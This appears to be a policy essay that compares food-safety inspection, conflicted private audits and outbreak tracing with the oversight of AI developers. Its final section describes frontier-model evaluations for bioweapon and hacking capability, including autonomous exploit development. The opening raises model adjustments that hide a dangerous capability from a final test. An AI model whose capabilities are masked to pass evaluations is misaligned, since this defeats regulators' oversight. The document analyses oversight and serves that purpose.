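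AI testing could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose a developer finds that a model gives dangerous help, adjusts it and gets a good result on a retest, then repeats this cycle several times before release. A regulator who sees only the last test will think the model is safe and miss the repeated failures, which might suggest that the adjustments are hiding the ability without removing it.

### Weekly checks, and fewer people to carry them out

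After the outbreak, FSIS told inspectors to check for specific *Listeria* risks every week at all ready-to-eat plants, including those under state inspection. The checks cover construction work, signs of poor sanitation such as condensation or cracked floors, and any positive *Listeria* results from the company's own testing. District offices are supposed to analyse the weekly data for systemic problems. This addresses the main failure in both outbreaks by giving someone who can escalate problems both the company's results and the inspectors' findings.

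A plant that has to reveal its positive results also has an incentive to find fewer of them, by swabbing less often or avoiding the dirtiest corners. FSIS is considering whether to require more *Listeria* testing and to make plants routinely submit all the microbial data that supports their HACCP plans. The second requirement would let the agency notice if a plant had stopped looking for contamination. Developers would have a similar incentive if a law made them report dangerous capabilities but let them decide how hard to look.

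FSIS has also broadened its laboratory tests to the whole *Listeria* family and revised its agreements with the states. In fiscal year 2025 it prioritized in-depth assessments of plants that, like Jarratt, rely on sanitation alone. *USDA to expand testing at deli counters* (Beach, 2026) reports that the department announced more testing at deli counters in October 2026. Testing in shops can catch contamination that a plant's tests miss, as Maryland's did. But a positive from an opened package may come from the shop's own slicer, and the meat is already on sale by the time it is tested. Boar's Head recalled more than 7 million pounds of meat in 2024, of which about 2.6 million were recovered.

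All of this takes staff, and FSIS lost 786 employees between January 2025 and June 2026. That total doesn't show how many were inspectors or how many did the in-depth assessments that follow a bad record. Losses among the assessors could be especially harmful, because weekly data is of little use if nobody has time to visit the plants that look worst. FSIS wrote in its review that expanding *Listeria* control would require matching funds, and federal money for state inspection had not increased since 2020. Jarratt, which Boar's Head closed in September 2024, reopened in February 2026, according to Marler.

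Canada's experience suggests that reforms can lose their effect over time. The House of Commons Agriculture Committee noted that a new policy on sampling ready-to-eat meat took effect in April 2009. The inquiry recommended that companies promptly disclose any threat to food safety without waiting for an inspector to ask. By 2011 the government was claiming progress on reducing risks and detecting outbreaks early, according to Food Safety News (2011).

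In 2024, Canada had another deadly *Listeria* outbreak. *Federal probe into deadly listeria outbreak finds major flaws with algorithm* (Robertson and Blaze Baum, 2025) reports that the CFIA's own inspector general found serious flaws in the algorithm that decides how often the agency inspects each facility. Many facilities had escaped scrutiny as a result, and the agency had missed its annual inspection targets. This is a warning for FSIS, which plans to use its weekly data to improve its own algorithm. Ranking plants by risk saves inspectors' time, but a plant the algorithm wrongly rates as safe may get too few visits for anyone to discover the error.

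In 2026 Canada also cut back on daily inspection, over the objections of the inspectors' union. Fewer visits mean fewer chances to see a problem, but how much that matters depends on what inspectors would have done during those visits. CFIA inspectors were already inspecting Bartor Road daily in 2008, but none of their tasks required them to look at the test results.

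## Private auditors paid by the plants they inspect

Government inspectors are in meat plants unusually often. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees most other foods, visits a plant only occasionally. Many food companies therefore also require their suppliers to pass a private audit. The auditor often spends a day or less on site, scores the plant against a checklist and writes a report that the plant can show to customers. The plant usually chooses and pays the auditor.

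Two of the worst US food-poisoning outbreaks of recent decades began at businesses that private auditors had recently rated "superior".

### Twelve positive tests at a peanut plant

Peanut Corporation of America (PCA) made peanut butter and peanut paste in Blakely, Georgia, which other companies used in crackers, ice cream and pet food. Between September 2008 and March 2009, 714 people in 46 states fell ill with the same strain of *Salmonella*, and the infection may have contributed to nine deaths, according to CDC's *2008-2009 Salmonella Outbreak Linked to Peanut Butter* (2009). Half of the patients were under 16. Including unreported cases, the projected total is above 22,000.

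In March 2008 Eugene Hatfield, an auditor from the American Institute of Baking (AIB), gave the Peanut Corporation of America (PCA) plant 910 points out of 1,000. The Tech's *Food Safety Problems Slip By Private Auditors* (2009) reports that he had less than a day to check a plant that processed several million pounds of peanuts a month. PCA knew he was coming and paid for the visit, and nobody required him to test for *Salmonella*.

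The same article describes Hatfield as an expert in fresh produce who didn't know that peanuts readily carry *Salmonella*. AIB's president disputes this in Food Engineering's *AIB claims mass media left out important information* (2009), saying Hatfield had extensive experience in the peanut industry. His expertise may not have mattered much, because a second auditing firm gave the plant 91 out of 100 a month later. Both firms gave high marks despite noting mould, a lack of leadership in quality assurance and a risk of cross-contamination. A former manager said the plant was thoroughly sanitised only before the annual inspection for Kellogg, one of its largest customers, and was a mess again within weeks.

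PCA had much better evidence than its auditors. Its products had tested positive for *Salmonella* 12 times since June 2007, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing *The Salmonella Outbreak* (2009). After one positive, the company had the sample tested again, then sent product to another laboratory and got a negative result. Stewart Parnell, PCA's president, told the plant manager to "turn them loose". On another occasion the manager admitted that a contaminated batch was already on a truck to Utah when the laboratory called with the result.

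*Salmonella* can be in one spoonful of peanut butter and absent from the next, so a company that keeps retesting will usually get the negative result it wants. If each sample from a contaminated batch has a 50% chance of testing positive, the chance of at least one negative in three retests is 1 − 0.5^3, or about 88%.

The laboratories reported the positive results only to PCA, and no law required them to tell anyone else. State inspectors visited the plant on FDA's behalf in 2007 and 2008, including one visit a day after a positive result, but they didn't test for *Salmonella*. Neither they nor Kellogg's auditors asked to see the company's records.

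Buyers also relied on certificates of analysis, which summarise laboratory results for a shipment. PCA officials fabricated some of them, declaring food free of pathogens when nobody had tested it or when tests had found pathogens, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Peanut Company President Receives Largest Criminal Sentence in Food Safety Case*. An auditor can't detect such a fabrication from the certificate alone, but can by asking the laboratory for its own copy of the results.

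In 2015 a federal judge sentenced Stewart Parnell to 28 years in prison, his brother Michael, a food broker, to 20, and Mary Wilkerson, the plant's former quality manager, to five. Prosecutors charged them with defrauding customers, not with sickening or killing anyone, according to Los Angeles Times' *Ex-peanut company exec gets 28 years in salmonella outbreak that killed 9* (2015). The Eleventh Circuit affirmed the judgment in *USA v. Michael Parnell, et al* (2018). In August 2025 the same court rejected the brothers' claim that their lawyers had failed them. It found enough evidence that Stewart had kept retesting contaminated product "until he got a negative result", according to Food Safety News' *Six years of appeals ends with the Parnell brothers still in federal* (2025).

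### What a buyer's own auditors found

Nestlé sent its own staff to inspect PCA's Blakely plant in 2002. They found rodent droppings, live beetles and no plan to control hazards such as *Salmonella*. Nestlé found similar problems at PCA's Texas plant in 2006 and rejected PCA as a supplier. Bart Stupak, the congressman who led the hearings, blamed the difference on who paid the auditors (*Stupak statement on industry's role in protecting the nation's food supply*).

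That is probably part of the explanation, but Nestlé and AIB visited Blakely six years apart, and Nestlé's auditors may simply have been more thorough. Stupak misinterpreted one of his other pieces of evidence. He quoted a December 2008 e-mail in which the AIB auditor told the plant manager "You lucky guy", and he said the audit it announced led to the "superior" rating. AIB replies that the e-mail was about an audit planned for 2009 that never took place. The dates support AIB, since the plant received the rating nine months before the e-mail.

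The audits that buyers did receive also contained warnings, which anyone who read past the score could have questioned. Another congressman, Henry Waxman, told company executives that an earlier private audit had recorded no critical control points at Blakely, which meant that PCA had no planned step for killing *Salmonella* (CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009)).

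### A higher score after the chlorine was gone

Jensen Farms, a family business in Colorado, grew cantaloupes and packed them on site. In 2011 its melons caused an outbreak of listeriosis that infected 147 people in 28 states and killed 33, according to the final figures in CDC's *Multistate Outbreak of Listeriosis Linked to Whole Cantaloupes from Jensen Farms, Colorado* (2011). One woman also had a miscarriage.

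On 25 July, less than six weeks before Colorado reported the first cluster of cases, an auditor spent about four hours at the packing shed and scored it 96%. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012) describes how the farm got that score.

A year earlier, when the farm cooled its melons in chlorinated water, it had scored 95%. The 2010 auditor, Jerry Walzel, reportedly told the owners that the cooler's recirculating water was a possible food safety "hotspot" and that they should consider other equipment. They bought a used potato-washing machine and stopped chlorinating the water. The farm's score the following year was a point higher. FDA later named the machine, which was hard to clean, and the untreated water as two probable causes of the outbreak.

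The 2011 auditor noticed the missing chlorine and wrote on the first page of his report that the wash water contained no antimicrobial. He took off no points, because the checklist penalised only breaches of FDA regulations. FDA had only guidance for cantaloupes, and it recommended treating the water with an antimicrobial. Walzel told the committee's staff that "guidelines are opinions", whereas regulations are law. The president of Primus Labs, the company responsible for the audit, said that its job was to check clients against baseline industry standards, and that it lacked the expertise to decide which better practices to promote.

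The audit also did not include swabs for *Listeria*. FDA took 39 samples at the farm on 10 September, and 13 were positive. If a third of the places an auditor might swab were contaminated, five random swabs would have found *Listeria* 87% of the time. Contamination may have been lighter in July, and FDA's investigators knew where to look, so the real chance was probably lower. Even so, a few swabs might have revealed more than the checklist did.

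The farm hired Primus from a list of about ten acceptable auditors that one of its large retail customers had supplied. Primus subcontracted the work to Bio Food Safety, whose president, Walzel, had also consulted for the farm. Walzel said he didn't remember whether he had given advice after the 2010 audit. An FDA official who had once been a private auditor said that auditors who give that kind of advice have an inherent conflict of interest.

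### Why nearly everyone passes

An auditor who fails a plant may lose that customer and put off others that hear about it. An auditor who wrongly passes a plant will usually suffer nothing, because most plants with poor controls never cause an outbreak that anyone traces to them. The plants' buyers could demand stricter audits, but many want a certificate mainly to protect themselves from liability, and they often accept the cheapest audit. In 2009 an audit could cost as little as $1,000, compared with about $8,000 for an FDA inspection.

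Announcing visits in advance also makes audits easier to pass. Notice helps ensure that the right staff and records are available, but a plant with weeks to prepare can show the auditor much better conditions than usual.

Passing an audit also carried few obligations. According to *Congressional Representatives Press FDA For Action on Third-Party Audits* (Carvajal, 2012), Jensen Farms didn't have to correct the faults its auditor listed, and the auditing firm didn't report even egregious failures to officials. Executives at Frontera Produce, which distributed the melons, could not recall a buyer ever asking a grower with a passing grade to fix something.

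Primus passed 98.1% of the facilities it audited in 2008, 97.5% in 2009 and 98.7% in 2010. Pass rates this high limit how much a buyer can learn from a pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of every 1,000 facilities are dangerous and that an auditor fails 20 of the 1,000. Even if all 20 are dangerous, so are 30 of the 980 that pass, and the chance that a buyer's supplier is dangerous falls only from 5% to about 3%. High pass rates don't prove that auditors are lenient, since growers know the checklist and can prepare for it.

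### What private audits can do

The best argument for private audits is that they reach places the government doesn't. Primus alone carried out about 15,000 a year. FDA didn't know PCA's Texas plant existed, but AIB had been there in 2008. However, AIB rated the plant "superior", 6abc reported, and *Salmonella* turned up there the next year.

Unlike regulators, large buyers can also drop a supplier without proving that it broke a law. FSIS lost the *Supreme Beef* case partly because it couldn't show that the plant itself had made the meat harmful, but Nestlé didn't need that kind of proof to reject PCA.

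Buyers can put pressure on auditors too. After the peanut outbreak, Costco stopped accepting AIB's audits, according to Supermarket News, and AIB set a guideline minimum of two days for an inspection. Kellogg began requiring suppliers to sample their plants for bacteria. After the cantaloupe outbreak, many large retailers started testing melons, and Primus expected buyers to insist that auditors take swabs (CIDRAP News' *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012)). Buyers have money at stake as well as their reputations, since the peanut recall cost Kellogg $65 million to $70 million, but they made these changes only after people had died.

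Few buyers can audit their own suppliers as Nestlé did. The co-owner of Vitamin Cottage, a grocery chain that sold PCA's peanuts, told Congress that small businesses lack the resources. Kellogg's chief executive wanted the FDA to inspect high-risk plants every year, so that companies could rely on one inspection instead of duplicating the work.

Government inspection would not necessarily have done better. Georgia's agriculture department aimed to test the Blakely plant for *Salmonella* once a year, but its two inspections in 2008 did not include a test. Westland/Hallmark, a California meat company, passed 17 private audits in 2007, and because it was a slaughterhouse it also had government inspectors. That year, an undercover video showed workers using forklifts to force sick cows into the slaughterhouse.

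### An experiment on who pays the auditor

Cases like these can't show how much the payment arrangement matters, because nobody knows what the same auditors would have reported if someone else had hired them. A randomized experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the arrangement's effect on pollution audits.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required heavily polluting factories to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and reported to the state regulator. Under existing safeguards, audit teams had to be recertified every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed false reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, when proper measurements at a typical textile factory would have cost around 40,000. Some auditors were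 evidently reporting measurements they had not taken.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions over two years. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a new auditing system and left the rest under the old one.

| | Usual system | Experimental system |
|---|---|---|
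| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | Fixed at 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Re-checks | Very little oversight | Unannounced re-measurement of a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Engineering colleges re-measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. Towards the end of the study, they also re-measured some plants audited under the usual system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements.

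Under the usual system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they presumably drew less suspicion than a very clean result would have. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people.

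Pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the experimental group when the researchers measured it about six months after the last audits, and the dirtiest plants had cut the most. Those plants had the most to fear from accurate reports, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant or having its electricity cut off, for readings far above the limit.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without re-checks, for example, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe, and without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. The new system also cost nearly twice as much per audit, and the researchers paid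 for it from a pool they had raised for the study. A permanent version would need a levy on plants or some other source of money.

### How far the result applies to food

Duflo and colleagues list food safety among the markets where audited firms commonly choose and pay their auditors, though they caution that their findings may not carry over to other sectors. The incentives are similar enough that the study is the best available evidence on how to reform food audits. But food audits are harder to re-check than pollution readings, which a second team can measure again, because they consist mostly of judgements about a plant on one day. A second auditor would have to arrive unannounced soon after the first, and preferably take swabs.

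That would probably have helped at Blakely, where the plant was clean only for its annual inspection. It would have done less at Jensen Farms, where the auditor truthfully reported that the water contained no antimicrobial. A more independent auditor using the same checklist would have had no reason to take off points. The farm needed a checklist that deducted points for this, or a buyer who read the first page of the audit report.

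### What US law requires of accredited auditors

Congress had begun to regulate some food auditors before the cantaloupe outbreak. The Food Safety Modernization Act, signed in January 2011, required FDA to set up an accreditation system for private auditors of imported food. Under the act and FDA's 2015 rules, accredited auditors must make unannounced visits, follow rules on conflicts of interest and submit reports of their regulatory audits to FDA. If they find a condition that could cause a serious risk to public health, they must notify FDA immediately.

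These requirements address several of the faults at PCA and Jensen Farms, but the system covers foreign suppliers, so it wouldn't have covered either company. At the time of the cantaloupe outbreak, FDA didn't regulate auditors of domestic food. Members of the House committee urged the agency to write rules addressing several of the faults, including the farm's final say over its auditor.

Even for imports, the audited company can choose and pay its auditor. Gujarat's auditors were certified too, and more than a quarter of their audits contained false reports of compliance. Certification alone may therefore not keep auditors honest, whether they inspect food companies or, as some bills propose, AI developers. The act allows FDA to visit a company the auditor has certified at any time to check the auditor's work, but it doesn't require the agency to re-check a fixed share of audits, as the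 researchers did in Gujarat.

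## How outbreaks are detected and traced to a plant

PCA could retest a batch of peanut butter until it got a clean result, but it couldn't do the same with samples from customers who fell ill, which went to laboratories the company didn't pay. Many public laboratories belong to PulseNet, a national network coordinated by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. Robert Scharff, an economist at Ohio State University, told Reason that PulseNet detected the peanut butter outbreak and that many more people would probably have fallen ill without the network.

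### From a sick person to a recall

CDC's *Foodborne Outbreak Investigation Timeline* gives a typical sequence for one patient:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Someone eats contaminated food |
| 3 | Symptoms begin |
| 5 | A doctor takes a sample of stool, urine or blood |
| 6–9 | A clinical laboratory identifies the bacterium |
| 9–16 | The laboratory ships the bacteria to a public health laboratory |
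| 16–21 | The public laboratory sequences their genome |
| 22 | State officials add the sequence to PulseNet |
| 23 | CDC compares it with sequences from other recent patients |

Officials usually need three to four weeks from the first symptoms to link a case to an outbreak, and can need longer for *Listeria*. Faster tests in clinics haven't eliminated this delay. Some can check for up to 22 pathogens in an hour, but sequencing requires living bacteria, which someone still has to grow in a culture. According to CIFOR, a council that writes guidelines for outbreak investigators, these tests reveal more cases but leave a smaller share of them available for sequencing.

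Bacteria accumulate small changes in their DNA as they multiply, so patients infected from the same source usually carry bacteria with nearly identical genomes. In December 2023, PulseNet flagged 13 closely related *Salmonella* infections in five states, the first sign of an outbreak that investigators later linked to charcuterie meats (Food Safety Magazine's *CDC Provides Insights on 2023-2024 Salmonella Outbreak Linked to Charcuterie-Style Meats* (2025)). Without the genomes, a few cases in each state would have looked like background illness.

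A match suggests that patients shared a source but doesn't identify it. Health officials interview the patients about everything they ate, often weeks earlier, and compare the answers with what healthy people eat, usually using a 2018–2019 survey of 38,743 people. Investigators then trace the suspected food back through the records of shops, distributors and processors. If several patients' purchases lead to one plant, the contamination probably happened there or earlier in the supply chain.

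Officials also test the food if they can still find any, though a negative result proves little. CDC's *Multistate Foodborne Outbreaks* explains that they can act on strong evidence from interviews without waiting for a laboratory to find the outbreak strain in food.

In the summer of 2026, the parasite *Cyclospora* contaminated iceberg lettuce. *Why the US cyclospora outbreak is difficult to trace* (Gunn, 2026) reported that investigators relied heavily on interviews because laboratories can't culture the parasite. The CDC could compare selected genetic markers from patients' samples, but not whole genomes as it does for bacteria.

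Michigan normally records 40 to 50 cases of cyclosporiasis a year. It found 58 in the week of 21 June and notified CDC on 25 June (Hasan, Leahy and colleagues, 2026, *Cyclosporiasis Outbreak in Michigan, May–July 2026*). About 70% of the patients interviewed there had eaten food from one restaurant chain, compared with 2% of earlier patients who had not travelled abroad. CDC named the chain as Taco Bell. Among 190 patients whose meals investigators examined in detail, 90% had eaten iceberg lettuce. FDA traced the lettuce to one supplier, Taylor Farms de Mexico, which announced a recall on 17 July.

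FDA withdrew a false-positive lettuce test, and by 19 July it had no confirmed positive from any product (CIDRAP's *After withdrawing false-positive test, FDA says Taylor Farms lettuce still a focus* (2026)). The interviews and supply records had been enough to justify a recall.

The recall came 22 days after Michigan alerted CDC. Before the recall, infections peaked at more than 1,000 in a single day. CDC's *Investigation Update* (2026) gives a final count of 12,883 confirmed cases in 21 states, with at least 570 hospitalizations and two deaths. By late July, Michigan had interviewed only 51% of its patients. The missing interviews probably mattered less than the timing of the first ones, since 190 meal histories were enough to point to lettuce.

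### Why most illnesses never appear in the count

A sick person enters the official figures only after seeing a doctor, giving a sample and testing positive. Researchers estimate the true number of illnesses by multiplying confirmed cases by a factor that accounts for the sick people left out at each step.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15% of people with *Salmonella* see a doctor, 20% of those give a sample, 95% of laboratories test for it and the test detects it 90% of the time. The share of infections that laboratories confirm is then:

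0.15 × 0.20 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 2.6%, or about 1 in 39

*Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* (Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues, 2025) puts the multiplier for *Salmonella*, the number of infections for each confirmed case, at about 39. Its figures imply about 56,000 confirmed cases and 2.2 million infections a year. Excluding infections that people caught abroad or from something other than food leaves an estimated 1.28 million, with a 90% credible interval of 866,000 to 1.76 million. The multiplier for serious *Listeria* infections is only 1.7, because most people who get one are ill enough to need a doctor.

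The *Salmonella* multiplier was 29.3 in CDC's 2011 estimates. It later rose, largely because the researchers changed how they accounted for people who don't seek care. Clinics had also adopted more sensitive tests. The increase in estimated *Salmonella* illnesses from 1.03 million to 1.28 million is therefore weak evidence that food became more dangerous.

Under-counting also hides small outbreaks. If each infection has a 1 in 39 chance of confirmation, an outbreak that infects 20 people has only a 9% chance of producing two confirmed cases, the minimum for a match. With 100 infections, the chance is 73%. A plant that occasionally makes a few people ill may never be detected.

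### How much illness PulseNet prevents

States joined PulseNet at different times and contributed different amounts of data. If the network prevents illness, reported cases should fall further in states that participate more. *An Economic Evaluation of PulseNet* (Scharff, Besser and colleagues, 2016) compared states in this way using data for 1994 to 2009, and estimated that the network prevents 266,522 *Salmonella* illnesses, 9,489 *E. coli* illnesses and 56 *Listeria* illnesses a year. That would save $507 million in medical costs and lost work, while the network costs public agencies $7.3 million.

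A separate model estimated that faster recalls prevent about 20,000 more illnesses. Even this smaller effect is uncertain, with a 90% interval for *Salmonella* of 3,750 to 33,021 (Healio, 2016). Most of the estimated benefit comes from contamination that was supposedly avoided because companies and regulators had become more careful.

That larger estimate is harder to trust. States that invested in PulseNet may also have improved their inspections or health advice. Food also crosses state lines, so a plant that cleans up for fear of PulseNet protects customers in states that haven't joined, and a comparison between states would miss that benefit. The study could not separate improvements in plants from better decisions by governments and consumers, according to Ohio State University's *EHE's Robert Scharff examines impact of CDC's PulseNet*. CDC funded the study and employed three of its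 six authors. The study left out companies' costs, but it also left out the value of preventing deaths, which would have increased the savings.

Chui and colleagues studied older Medicare patients and found no faster national decline in hospital stays for *Salmonella* after 1997, soon after PulseNet began. This is another reason for caution, because the estimate for *Salmonella* equals about a fifth of the 1.4 million annual infections they cite. However, their data end in 2004 and states joined PulseNet gradually, so both results could be right.

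Newer research looks at genome sequencing, which replaced PulseNet's original, less precise method of DNA fingerprinting. Australian states and territories introduced sequencing for *Salmonella* at different times between 2016 and 2023. *The impact of integrated genomic surveillance on non-typhoidal Salmonella infection in Australia* (Nghiem, Mai and colleagues, 2025) associates it with 11.6% to 12.7% fewer cases in its main models, and with 7.9% and 17.5% fewer in checks using two other methods. The fall was statistically clear only for the 20 most common types, which is consistent with a real effect because laboratories sequence those types first. But from late 2018 to mid-2022, Tasmania and the Northern Territory were the only places in the study that had not started sequencing, so the comparison for the pandemic years relies on two small populations.

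FDA economists found a much smaller benefit in the United States. In *An economic evaluation of the Whole Genome Sequencing source tracking program*, Brown, Allard and colleagues (2021) estimated that each 1,000 genomes added to a public database was associated with about six fewer illnesses per pathogen a year. Nghiem and colleagues put the effect at 1.5% of *Salmonella* illnesses and note that the analysis used national yearly totals, which can't account for differences between states. Tracing outbreaks very likely prevents illness, but how much it prevents is uncertain.

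### Evidence that companies do not control

A company can choose its auditor, swab only the cleaner parts of its plant or withhold a bad result. It can't influence samples taken from sick customers, so outbreak detection can hold companies accountable when audits don't. At Boar's Head, for example, genetic matching linked the liverwurst to patients even though government samples of product from the plant had tested negative.

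This evidence can lead to a recall within days, and victims can use it in court. Wells and Armour (2026) reported in *Cyclospora Boosts Fears That Worse Foodborne Outbreaks Are Ahead* that Bill Marler has already sued Taco Bell for people who say its food gave them *Cyclospora*. A restaurant chain that can be sued over a supplier's lettuce has a reason to check its suppliers. Scharff thinks that most of the illnesses PulseNet prevents are prevented because companies fear lawsuits and lost sales. His study didn't measure companies' behaviour directly, but the explanation is plausible for large brands, which have the most to lose.

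Regulators also learn from outbreaks where their rules are inadequate. The ban on *E. coli* O157:H7 in ground beef followed the Jack in the Box outbreak, and the *Salmonella* standards for chicken parts followed the one linked to Foster Farms. Without a way to connect patients to products, the government would have had much less reason to adopt either rule.

The main weakness of this system is that it detects an outbreak only after people fall ill. By the time investigators trace the outbreak to a fresh food, customers may have eaten most of it, as happened with Maple Leaf's meat. Tracing can shorten an outbreak and deter the next one, but it can't replace controls in the plant.

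### FoodNet and the cuts of 2025

CDC tracks long-term trends through a different programme, FoodNet, which began in 1995 and covers about 16% of the US population. Staff in ten states regularly contact more than 700 clinical laboratories to check that they have reported every infection. The Petrie-Flom Center (2025), a health law centre at Harvard, points out that no other national system for foodborne illness does this. The others rely on incoming reports, so a fall in their figures might mean less illness or less reporting.

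In July 2025 CDC cut the number of pathogens that FoodNet sites must track from eight to two, *Salmonella* and toxin-producing *E. coli*. Tracking *Campylobacter*, *Cyclospora*, *Listeria*, *Shigella*, *Vibrio* and *Yersinia* is now optional. CDC says in *About FoodNet* that other systems now monitor the same infections and that the change lets staff concentrate on core work. It adds that FoodNet was never meant to detect outbreaks and that PulseNet has not changed.

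When the *Cyclospora* outbreak began a year later, several senators blamed the cut. The evidence mostly supports CDC on this point, because Michigan and Ohio, which had most of the early cases, are not FoodNet sites, and Michigan noticed the surge through its own reporting system. But CDC's answer doesn't address the loss of reliable data on trends. Scallan Walter and colleagues used FoodNet data to estimate that foodborne *Campylobacter* causes 1.87 million illnesses a year, more than any other bacterium they studied. Future estimates may have to use less complete data.

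Limited funding was probably part of the reason. Barbara Kowalcyk, a food safety researcher at George Washington University, says FoodNet's own funding was not cut but had never been enough to track eight pathogens properly (Henderson, 2026, *Experts Set Record Straight on FoodNet, CDC Cuts*). She has also said that federal food safety budgets haven't kept up with inflation, according to Food Safety Tech.

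Other cuts may have done more to slow the response in 2026. The Trump administration has cut billions of dollars from public health and dismissed thousands of federal health workers, Wells and Armour report. CDC had eliminated several laboratory positions by June 2025, according to Food Safety News (2025). The agency also lost staff who normally worked on malaria overseas but could help during an outbreak at home. Local health officials in West Virginia couldn't keep up with interviews, according to environmental health expert Bob Custard in *Record cyclosporiasis outbreak tests the response of a 'weakened' health system* (Noguchi, 2026). Tracing this outbreak depended on interviews, so a shortage of interviewers is a more likely cause of delay than the change to FoodNet.

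The six pathogens remained optional in 2026. In April, consumer groups and food industry representatives jointly asked Congress for more money for FoodNet and CDC's other food safety work (Consumer Federation of America's *Broad Group of Stakeholders Asks Congress to Fund CDC Food Safety Program* (2026)), and they wrote to the Senate again in July. Companies have their own reason to want this funding, because quick tracing can spare producers whose food is safe.

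### What makes tracing possible

Investigators can usually trace an outbreak when four conditions hold:

- The harm happens repeatedly, so that they can look for what the victims have in common.
- It leaves a physical signature, such as a bacterial genome, that connects the victims to each other and to a product.
- Public laboratories collect those signatures and compare them in one place.
- Records show who supplied the product at each stage.

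Investigators can sometimes find the source of an outbreak despite a weak signature. They could in the lettuce outbreak because thousands of people were ill, many had eaten at the same chain, and the chain knew where it had bought its lettuce. With 20 patients and no genomes, they might never have found the source.

Harm from AI models would often be harder to trace than foodborne illness. Cyberattacks happen often enough for investigators to compare them, but a biological attack might happen only once, and investigators couldn't tell from the pathogen alone whether an AI model had helped. Text and code usually carry no reliable mark of the model that produced them, and the best record of how someone used a model may be the developer's own logs. Mandatory reporting of AI incidents could give regulators some of that evidence, but much of it would still come from the company being investigated,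 unlike a patient's sample in a food outbreak.

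## How developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities today

If investigators might never connect an attack to the AI model that helped with it, a lot depends on what the developer learns before release. Developers publish most of their test results in system cards, reports that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a detailed recent example. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was the company's first model to reach "Critical" for hacking, the level above "High" in its safety framework.

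The framework covers three risks. OpenAI rated Astra High for help with biological or chemical weapons, Critical for hacking, and below High for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to do AI research.

### Testing for help with biological weapons

OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns help for novices, and the company assumes that novices struggle most with laboratory work, especially the practical know-how people pick up at the bench. Its main tests are therefore four sets of questions about laboratory methods and experiments that went wrong. OpenAI compares Astra's scores with those of human experts, and no novices take part. For three of the sets, the company's threshold is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

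| Question set | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column matters because OpenAI trains Astra to decline dangerous questions, so the plain score can understate the model's capability. On the tacit-knowledge set, Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly, and OpenAI counted another 16 refusals as correct. Leaving the refusals out gives 38 of 44, or 86%, which is still above the threshold. The result would change only if Astra had refused mostly questions it couldn't answer.

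Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High. The company believes two of the three sets may now be too easy to show differences between models, and says laboratory trials with people could still change its conclusion.

A model would count as Critical in biology if it could help an expert create a new kind of threat, or complete the whole process without human help. OpenAI tested for this with four tasks that involved predicting laboratory results, such as how a change to a protein affects what it does. It also used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which doesn't refuse, for these tasks. Astra fell short of all four thresholds. It came closest on a task about virus shells, where it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600.

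This result is less certain than the High rating. Three of the four tasks are new, and OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary. It consulted 14 outside experts about the new tasks, but doesn't say whether it set the thresholds before or after seeing Astra's scores. The order matters because a meat plant that chose its minimum cooking temperature after reading the thermometer could always meet it.

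### Testing for hacking

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in hacking if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general instruction. In August, OpenAI announced that early results were too strong to rule out the Critical level.

Some of the standard tests had stopped being useful. In ExploitBench, a model must turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, even at its lowest reasoning-time setting. OpenAI warns that Astra may have seen some of these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that.

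OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. The newer flaws may be harder, and OpenAI may have scored the two sets differently, but the 100% score alone would be misleading.

The most direct evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (helper programs that work in parallel). Human experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts found that this build of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break the official release. A tester who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure.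 In a separate test, Astra exploited a hardened operating-system kernel in less than 12 hours.

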